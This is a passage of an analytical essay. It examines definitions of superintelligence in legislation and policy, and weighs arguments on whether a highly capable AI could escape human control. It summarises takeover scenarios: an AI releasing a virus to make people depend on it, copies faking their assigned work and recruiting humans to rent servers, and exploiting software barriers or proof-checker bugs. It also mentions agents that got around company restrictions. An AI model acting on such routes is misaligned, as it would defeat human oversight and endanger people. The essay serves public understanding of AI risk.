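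Because the bill's ban starts at "match", it would cover AI that only equals humans, which is easy to miss in other accounts of the bill. An announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". An Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describes a ban on AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. As Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, so the bill would also ban AGI.

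The bill might apply to a product that was already available. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Whether Astra would be illegal would depend on how a court interpreted "a broad range" and whether "human" meant a typical person or an expert. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

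The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Sanders and Casar cite recent failures of control as a reason for the bill, including a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI got around the company's restrictions. They could answer that some existing AI is dangerous enough to ban, but that argument would apply to dangerous AI in general and would depend little on whether the AI is superintelligent by any of the researchers' definitions.

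The second half of the definition is closer to the public claim. It doesn't require breadth, so a system that excelled only at science and persuasion would meet it if those two abilities were enough to disempower humanity. The first step in the argument that people could not control such a system is that they would be enough. The bill leaves regulators and courts to decide whether that is true before any system has demonstrated it. The precursor list may be meant to help, since testers can check whether a model gives useful advice on weapons much more easily than whether it could overthrow a government.

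Cappelletti notes that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

### The president's order

President Donald Trump uses the word most broadly, to mean AI in general. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents, as far as the law permits. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order mentions is a vote among Trump's followers on social media, who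 preferred the name to "superior intelligence" by 65 percent to 35.

The order defines the term using the definition of AI already in US law. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Spam filters and programs that suggest films both qualify. The order sets no required level of ability and does not compare AI with people.

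This definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new one to Congress. No proposal seems to have become public by early December. Existing laws, regulations and contracts still refer to artificial intelligence, and Wiley's lawyers warn that federal terminology could diverge from the terms used in state laws and international technical standards.

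The executive branch's use of "Super Intelligence" confuses the debate about control. Under that usage, the claim that super intelligence cannot be controlled is plainly false, because the term includes spam filters, which anyone can switch off. A ban on super intelligence would also outlaw most modern software that makes recommendations. A federal official discussing the Sanders-Casar bill would have to explain that "artificial superintelligence" is only a small part of "Super Intelligence" and may not exist yet.

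Trump sometimes seems to have more than ordinary AI in mind. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China. The remark makes sense if superintelligence is a decisive technology that one country could get first, but not if the word also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. But when he set up a federal task force in October, he wrote in a post that its job was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). There he must have meant AI in general, because no country can continue to lead in something that does not exist yet.

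### Definitions that settle the question

One way to check whether a definition assumes an answer to the question of control is to apply it to two imaginary systems. Both have the abilities the definition requires, but people can control only one of them.

| Definition | Does the controllable system count? | Does the uncontrollable system count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper | Yes | Yes |
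| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Fry's comment | No, such a system is impossible | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Only if it might plausibly escape control later | Yes, if it could escape by changing itself |
| Sanders and Casar, first half | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders's post on X | No | Yes |
| Suleyman, humanist superintelligence | Yes | No, unless good intentions in the design are enough |
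| Trump's order | Yes | Yes |

In a post on X, according to Axios, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Under that definition, "superintelligence cannot be controlled" is true because of what the word means, like "bachelors are unmarried". This does not establish whether anyone will build such a mind, or whether AI that was better than any human at science and persuasion would be one. Someone who accepts the definition still has to show that those abilities would put a system beyond control. Microsoft defines humanist superintelligence as controllable, which likewise leaves open whether anyone can build AI that is both highly capable and reliably obedient.

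People who use the word in these two ways can agree about every fact and still appear to disagree. Imagine a system that outperforms every scientist but that its owners can always shut down, even when it would prefer to keep running. Sanders could say it isn't a superintelligence because it can't operate beyond human control, while Suleyman could present it as proof that superintelligence is controllable. Testing the system wouldn't settle the argument, because they would differ only about what the word means.

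Lawmakers can have good reasons to mention control in a legal definition. They want to prevent a particular danger, and banning only uncontrollable AI would let them do so without banning useful AI. But any developer could then argue that its own system is under control. Prosecutors would have to prove that it isn't, possibly before the system had done any harm, and experts disagree about whether such systems can be controlled. A definition based only on ability, like the first half of Sanders and Casar's, avoids this problem, but it would ban a system even if its makers had shown that people could control it.

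A definition of superintelligence that leaves out control is better for testing the public claim, because evidence can then count for or against the idea that a system with certain abilities could escape control.

### Who benefits from the word

Other critics object that talk of superintelligence serves the people who claim power over it. James O'Sullivan made this argument in a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*.

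Talk of superintelligence can serve the interests of those who use the word. If superintelligence is close and will decide the future, whoever is building it has a strong case for more money and fewer obstacles, and whoever promises to restrain it has a strong case for more authority. Altman's predictions also advertise what his company sells. OpenAI's policy paper warns that the economic gains could end up with a few firms "like OpenAI". In one speech, Trump used the race for superintelligence to argue for American dominance and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have officials draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

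But many people use the word against their own interests. Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies support the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause the work their employers pay them to do. They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course. Sanders uses the word to argue for taking power away from technology companies. O'Sullivan could reply that Sanders is also making a claim to power, since it would go to a new federal department.

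The idea is also much older than the industry that now benefits from it. Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, when no company was trying to sell one. And a claim can be true even when it benefits the person making it, as when a dentist who earns money from fillings finds a real cavity. It is sensible to check a company's forecasts by asking which abilities it is predicting, by what date, and how anyone outside the company could verify them.

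## Whether greater intelligence gives power over people

People who say that nobody could control an AI system that surpassed every human at science and persuasion often rely on the general principle that the more intelligent side wins a contest. On that principle, the system's specific abilities hardly matter, as long as they add up to greater intelligence. If the principle is false, anyone making the claim has to show how skill at science and persuasion would give the system power.

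### The argument from the intelligence gap

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used transcripts of Lex Fridman's interview podcast to reconstruct how prominent people argue about AI risk. Language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones. In the first version, two models did this independently and a third reconciled their answers. A revision from September 2026 covers episodes 1 to 493 and contains 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

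The argument from the intelligence gap has four steps in their reconstruction:

1. AI quickly reaches human-level intelligence and passes it.
2. A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones.
3. People therefore cannot control such an AI, negotiate with it or compete with it.
4. The imbalance exposes them to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

Only four speakers made the intelligence-gap argument, in six chains of reasoning. The most common pessimistic argument, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is about AI with the wrong goals. It assumes the intelligence-gap argument's conclusion, that a "sufficiently capable" AI would override humanity. The counts suggest that people argue more often about what goals an AI would have than about whether it would overpower humanity, though most of Fridman's guests who discussed AI risk were academics or technology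 executives and don't represent the public.

Three optimists on the podcast disputed the link between intelligence and power, arguing that intelligence and autonomy are separable, so a brilliant system can remain a tool. Truong and colleagues also paired optimists with pessimists and looked for each pair's earliest disagreement. About 40 percent of these disagreements were over what causes what, and only 11 percent were over value judgements. Whether intelligence leads to power is a causal question, so examples can be evidence either way.

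### Gorillas, grandmasters and shareholders

Most of the evidence for the principle is by analogy. One example is the "gorilla problem" from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do about forests and hunting. A species can evidently lose control of its future to a more intelligent one without being hated, without a war, and without understanding what is happening.

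However, gorillas did not design humans, train them or test them in a laboratory first. Humans also gained power over gorillas with farms and rifles, which no one person could have produced alone. An unarmed person alone in a gorilla's territory would not be able to control the animal, however intelligent that person was.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gives a counterexample: elephants are far cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. But elephants would gain nothing from controlling gnats, and they can't invent insecticide. This suggests that intelligence brings power over other species mainly when it is enough to produce technology, and a system that surpassed every human scientist would have that much intelligence.

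An amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky has often used this example to answer people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. Their failure to think of a winning move does not mean that there isn't one.

But chess players start with equal forces, and neither can change the rules or remove the other's pieces except by capturing them. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to a competent club player. An AI system that has no money or legal rights, and that other people can switch off, also starts at a disadvantage. The chess analogy works only if the system can gain resources before its opponents use their advantage.

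In human institutions, less expert people often direct more expert ones. Voters dismiss governments whose economists know far more than they do, and shareholders who can't read a circuit diagram replace the heads of chip companies. Grace adds that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

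Grace doubts the objection that humans are too similar for these differences to reveal much about a far larger gap, because top performers are often a long way ahead of mediocre ones. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match the world champion until 1997.

A more serious problem is that shareholders can control a chief executive without outwitting the executive. They hire auditors about as clever as the executive and rely on courts, on rivals who want the job, and on the executive's wish for a salary and fear of prison. Even so, Enron's executives deceived their shareholders for years while the auditors approved the accounts. The weaker side can direct the stronger if it holds something the stronger side needs and can find checkers about as able as the stronger side. For an AI system better than every human at science, the only such checkers might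 be other AI systems.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In "We'd Lose", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest argument that people would lose. The superintelligence they discuss has far more abilities than the public claim assumes.

Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Connecting more chips is sometimes enough to increase computing power tenfold, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

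A system confined to computers would still need to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could get money online and pay or persuade people to do physical work for it until it had machines of its own. They think it would then develop technology that people could not match. Lawfare quotes their comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" fighting a modern army.

An officer in 1825 could imagine better cannon, but not a guided missile. Yudkowsky has made the same point elsewhere about air conditioning. Someone from the tenth century could think of clever ways to cool a house, such as running a stream through it, but wouldn't recognise an air conditioner's blueprint as a solution, because it depends on physics they didn't know.

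Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about how an AI might take over, which they stress is only an illustration. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts it, the AI releases a seemingly mild virus that later causes cancers. People then depend on the AI for cures and can't risk switching it off, so it never has to fight an army.

*Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, part of the book's online supplement, also rejects the hope that machines will have some weakness that makes the contest fair. It compares this hope to a film that dodos might make about the human invasion of Mauritius, in which existential angst paralyses the humans just long enough for the dodos to peck them to death.

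Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would help if well-meaning people built the system first, because in their view current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they believe that people could solve this problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, and would like to see superintelligence built once it is solved. They fear that the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

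The dodo story is a good answer to wishful thinking, but it shows only that nothing guarantees people an advantage, not that they lack one. The cavalry comparison has a bigger flaw, because a modern army wins with the ammunition it brings and the factories that supply it. One modern engineer sent back to 1825 would know about guided missiles but still spend years trying to get decent steel. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the AI to get from knowing how to build such technology to having it, quickly or secretly, while people still control most of the world's factories.

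Others who expect AI to bring overwhelming power think its owners will hold that power. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its proponents believe that the first country or company to build superintelligence could neutralise everyone else's defences, and they assume that the builders would stay in control. Proponents of the extinction doctrine, including Yudkowsky and Soares, agree that superintelligence would bring this power but think its builders would not stay in control.

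One paper that Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance doctrine compares a country that was alone in having superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs; their advantages were steel, horses, smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. The conquest is poor evidence that the more intelligent side wins, but it shows that a small force can topple an empire by recruiting its subjects and neighbours.

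### Power from tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think these arguments confuse capability with power, the ability to change the world. Human brains have changed very little since the Stone Age, but human power has grown enormously because people built tools and institutions. They see AI as another tool, comparable to electricity, so they think an advanced AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. They expect institutions and regulation to slow the spread of AI into dangerous areas, often by decades. That would leave time to develop many kinds of control, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. In slides for a talk, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

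Comparing AI with people who have AI is fairer than comparing it with people who have only pen and paper. But people with AI have an advantage over AI alone only while the people add something. For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone, but today the human contributes almost nothing.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review, Narayanan and Kapoor say their division of labour does not apply to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. They also doubt that AI could be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Their essay is therefore stronger as an argument that nobody will build such a system than as a guide to what would happen if somebody did.

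Grace grants that superhuman AI might exist but doubts that intelligence would give it power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from systems, such as banking, that let strangers cooperate.

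A machine somewhat cleverer than Bob would therefore not automatically have somewhat better technology than he does. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, working on it. Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few best minds. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a problem that all of humanity could not.

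Several of her other objections concern what an AI system would lack:

- It might have no right to own property or vote, and the wages for its work would go to its owners.
- Employers might prefer a slightly worse worker whom they could trust.
- Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Superhuman AI might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people do.
- All the AI in the world might at first add up to only a small share of the world's thinking.

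Grace also applies the standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. Their goals differ from the public's, and they can do things no individual can, but people have mostly kept them within bounds. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or call the police. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but then the argument has to rest on them and not on superior ability alone. She concludes that catastrophe is a reasonable worry but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

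### Earning, copying and recruiting

An AI system that starts without resources might acquire them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI no smarter than humans could do this through numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training can then run many copies. Using one set of estimates for a human-level system built around 2036, he calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each.

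People could still turn the computers off. Karnofsky thinks the AI copies might get around this by using promises, payment or threats to recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. The property would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Alternatively, the copies could stay on the company's servers and fake their assigned work.

The estimates behind his calculation are very uncertain. He also assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, because he is asking only whether they would succeed. Even so, his argument weakens Grace's. She is right that a system would need money, allies and access, but people can give it these, and businesses would have good reasons to run millions of copies, so no one would have to trick them into it.

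The two abilities in the public claim are also unusually well suited to filling these gaps, since scientific discoveries can earn money and persuasion can win allies. Grace herself imagines a future in which AI systems have no property or votes but speak so movingly that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. Her objections are therefore more convincing against a merely intelligent system than against an exceptionally persuasive one.

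### Losing control without a contest

All these arguments are about who would win a contest, but people could also lose control without one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even people who have no vote can use this dependence to get what they want, for instance by going on strike.

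As AI does more of the work, companies and governments depend less on people. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because this is cheaper, and its competitors would then have to do the same. After a few years, its managers might approve plans they couldn't have written and can't really judge. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. Changes in one area would also affect others, since companies run largely by AI could pay for lobbying against laws that protect human jobs.

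Amadori and colleagues count this gradual process among the ways humanity could lose control of superintelligence. But it requires only AI that is cheaper than people and about as good, not superintelligence. It could happen even if every system obeyed, so it is a reason to think that controlling each system might not be enough, but not evidence that people could not control a particular system.

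Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people saw this coming, their means of reversing it, such as voting, would weaken as it went on. A country could return to human management in theory, but in practice that would be like giving up electricity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives who might leave most or all big decisions to AI. Such an executive would officially be in charge, but if the AI was usually right, overruling it would usually cost money, and the board would soon want an explanation.

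Public debate pays little attention to the possibility that AI would end human agency by taking over people's decisions and roles. Truong and colleagues found only two podcast guests who argued that this would happen.

### If there are many rival systems

Yudkowsky and Soares's cavalry comparison pits a single superintelligence against all of humanity, but several companies are building similar systems. Two of the optimists in Truong and colleagues' study expected rival AIs to keep one another in check, with defensive systems at least as clever as any attacker. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. A system far better than any human at science would then have no special advantage, because its opponents would have similar systems.

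Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs' goals differed from people's and the AIs were willing to cooperate with one another. It would help only if some of the most capable systems were reliably on people's side, which means someone must already have solved control or alignment for those systems. Developers who use similar training methods may also produce systems with similar faults.

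Rivalry might not last. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. A balance of power also works best where defence is about as easy as attack. If one system helped somebody release a dangerous virus, a hundred well-behaved systems could design vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute them.

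While it lasted, rivalry would speed up the gradual loss of control, because a company that had people check its AI's decisions would fall behind one that didn't. People would be like a small country surrounded by great powers. Some small countries have stayed independent by playing their neighbours off against one another, but Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, when three rival empires agreed to divide what was left of it.

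## What superhuman science would add

Scientific ability could weaken people's control over an AI system by producing technology that gives power to whoever holds it, speeding up AI research until safety work falls behind, or leading people to rely on results they can't check. These possibilities are easier to judge than they were a year ago because AI has overtaken people at solving open problems in mathematics.

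### The record in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking counts how often papers mention a problem, which measures fame better than depth. Of the top 300 problems, 95 were solved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88 of these, and people working without AI solved the other seven, according to figures from the same analysis in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

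The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November after months of work with the company's Claude models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

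AI has also produced mathematics in bulk. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the proofs and repair 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for work at the frontier.

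Mathematics is an unusually good subject for AI. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts and score each one automatically. Most sciences lack at least one of these advantages.

### From discovery to power

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but it is so slightly faster than the usual method that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses to follow once mathematicians or AI models have understood and applied the new ideas.

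A useful discovery gives power to whoever holds it, which may not be the AI that made it. If a company's AI designs a better battery and the company builds it, the company gains power without losing any control over the AI. The AI gains power only if it keeps a discovery secret, or if people build something for it without understanding what the thing does.

Physical work also takes time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, one to work out what to make and nine to test and manufacture it. A system that did the thinking instantly would cut the total to nine years. It could save more by choosing better experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with calculation, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins. But a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Computer chips take months to make, and a chip factory takes years to build. A system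 working in secret would also have to order materials and equipment, and each supplier could become suspicious.

Software has far fewer of these delays. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it within minutes, without needing a factory. The barriers that confine an AI system are mostly software, and a system better than any human at computer science might understand them better than the people who built them.

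### AI research by AI

AI research happens mostly on computers too, and its results can improve the system that produces them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far this had gone at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

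The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models are improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could speed up other developers.

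If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability comes from its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
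2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making the labour k times as productive makes discovery only √k times as fast. The labour must therefore be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

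Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, although people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and the second step assumes a balance between labour and computing power that nobody has measured well.

Direct tests of whether AI can do research alone have gone much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. The agent did all the engineering without help. But the researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded both of the agent's papers as clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

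The agent's first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half its budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

The company Prime Intellect found a similar weakness when it had agents do AI research without internet access. Some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked best all resembled published ones.

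These studies are compatible with METR's finding. Inside a company, people can choose the questions and drop the bad ideas while AI does most of the work in between, which could double the pace even if no model is a good independent researcher. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, but those few decisions may matter more than all the others combined. The studies are also small, and they tested models that were already several months old by December.

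### The intelligence explosion

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Economists and AI forecasters describe this with a number called r, which is how many times software capability (S) doubles when cumulative research effort (C) doubles. In symbols, S is proportional to C^r. Software capability means how much useful AI work the same computers can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

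Suppose that AI takes over all AI research, that the number of chips stays the same, and that the AI's research output rises in step with its capability. Then:

1. Doubling C means doing as much research again as everyone has ever done. Each doubling therefore takes twice as much work as the one before.
2. Each doubling of C makes the software 2^r times as capable, so the AI works 2^r times as fast.
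3. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each takes about 13 percent less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes three and a half months. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15 percent longer, and the tenth takes three and a half years. Software keeps improving in all three cases, but the doublings get faster only when r is greater than 1.

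With r at 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which no real process can achieve. At some point r has to fall below 1 as software approaches whatever limits exist, so the size of an explosion depends on how far away those limits are.

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho, 2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI in general, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden think full automation of AI research would probably produce at least three years of progress in less than one year, but they see only about a 20 percent chance of it producing ten years of progress in that time.

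The pace of research depends heavily on experiments, which need computing power. In Cotra's simple model, twice as much AI labour on the same chips produces only √2 times as much research. The threshold for r then rises from 1 to 2, because half of the benefit disappears at each round. An r of 1.4, measured while researchers and computing power were growing together, would then be too low for an explosion. But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the true threshold is probably between 1 and 2. Buying more chips would also help, but it would bring back manufacturing delays.

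METR's finding does not show that r is above the threshold, because research speeds up while AI is taking over more of it even if r is low, and it can slow down again afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That would be some evidence for a high r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

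### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, thinks that a claim of such rapid and sustained growth needs very strong evidence and that its supporters have not provided any. He gives several reasons to expect slower growth:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
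- A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, however much the other parts speed up.
- Physics limits how small chips can get and how much energy they can use.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

The first point is correct, but r already includes it. Even when r is 1.4, each doubling takes more work than the last, and progress speeds up only because the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. The chip industry could add researchers only by hiring them.

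How fast chess programs appear to improve depends on the scale used to measure them. In the usual rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten. A program that gained 400 points every few years would be making linear progress on that scale, but its opponents would soon have almost no chance of winning. Physical limits exist, but nothing suggests they lie near the level of the best human scientist.

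Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. They are why experiments matter so much to the calculation above, and a single task that only people could do would eventually limit the pace of everything else. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing could be such a task. That bottleneck would be temporary if models acquired this judgement, and a system better than every human at science as a whole would have it by definition.

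Thorstad wrote before METR's assessment, which provides some of the evidence he found missing. The assessment also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A year earlier, METR (2025) had asked experts how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI were beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, and their median answer was only about 20 percent. Still, a doubled pace is far short of an explosion, and Thorstad's doubts about whether such growth can last remain reasonable.

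### Less time for safety work

People could fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. If AI progress doubled in speed, the people who test models would have half as long to study each improvement before the next one arrived. AI can help them too, but it helps most with tasks that have a clear score, such as making a model better at programming. Finding out what goals a model has usually lacks a clear score, because a model may behave well in tests for more than one reason. AI may therefore speed up work on capability more than work on safety, unless developers spend more on safety.

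Measuring the speed-up is a safety task, and it has proved difficult. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. METR had access to private data for the next report, in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. The two organisations could still disagree about the threshold after seeing extensive evidence, even though the models were far weaker than a superintelligence.

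### Results that people can check

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to settle, even though it is far beyond what any person could have written. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, volunteers had confirmed four things:

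1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the one that mathematicians mean.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

The checks did not require anyone to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, and they would have been the same for a model that tried to deceive mathematicians.

The checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language would run to 60,000 pages. Mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas, but they can safely use the theorem in the meantime.

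Even this checking can fail. A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, and when Leech and colleagues looked at OpenAI's October results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The checking programs can also contain errors. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a burst of bugs in them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless asked to, and he responded by building a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. But these problems are narrow, because people can compare a one-page statement with the original and run a dozen different checkers.

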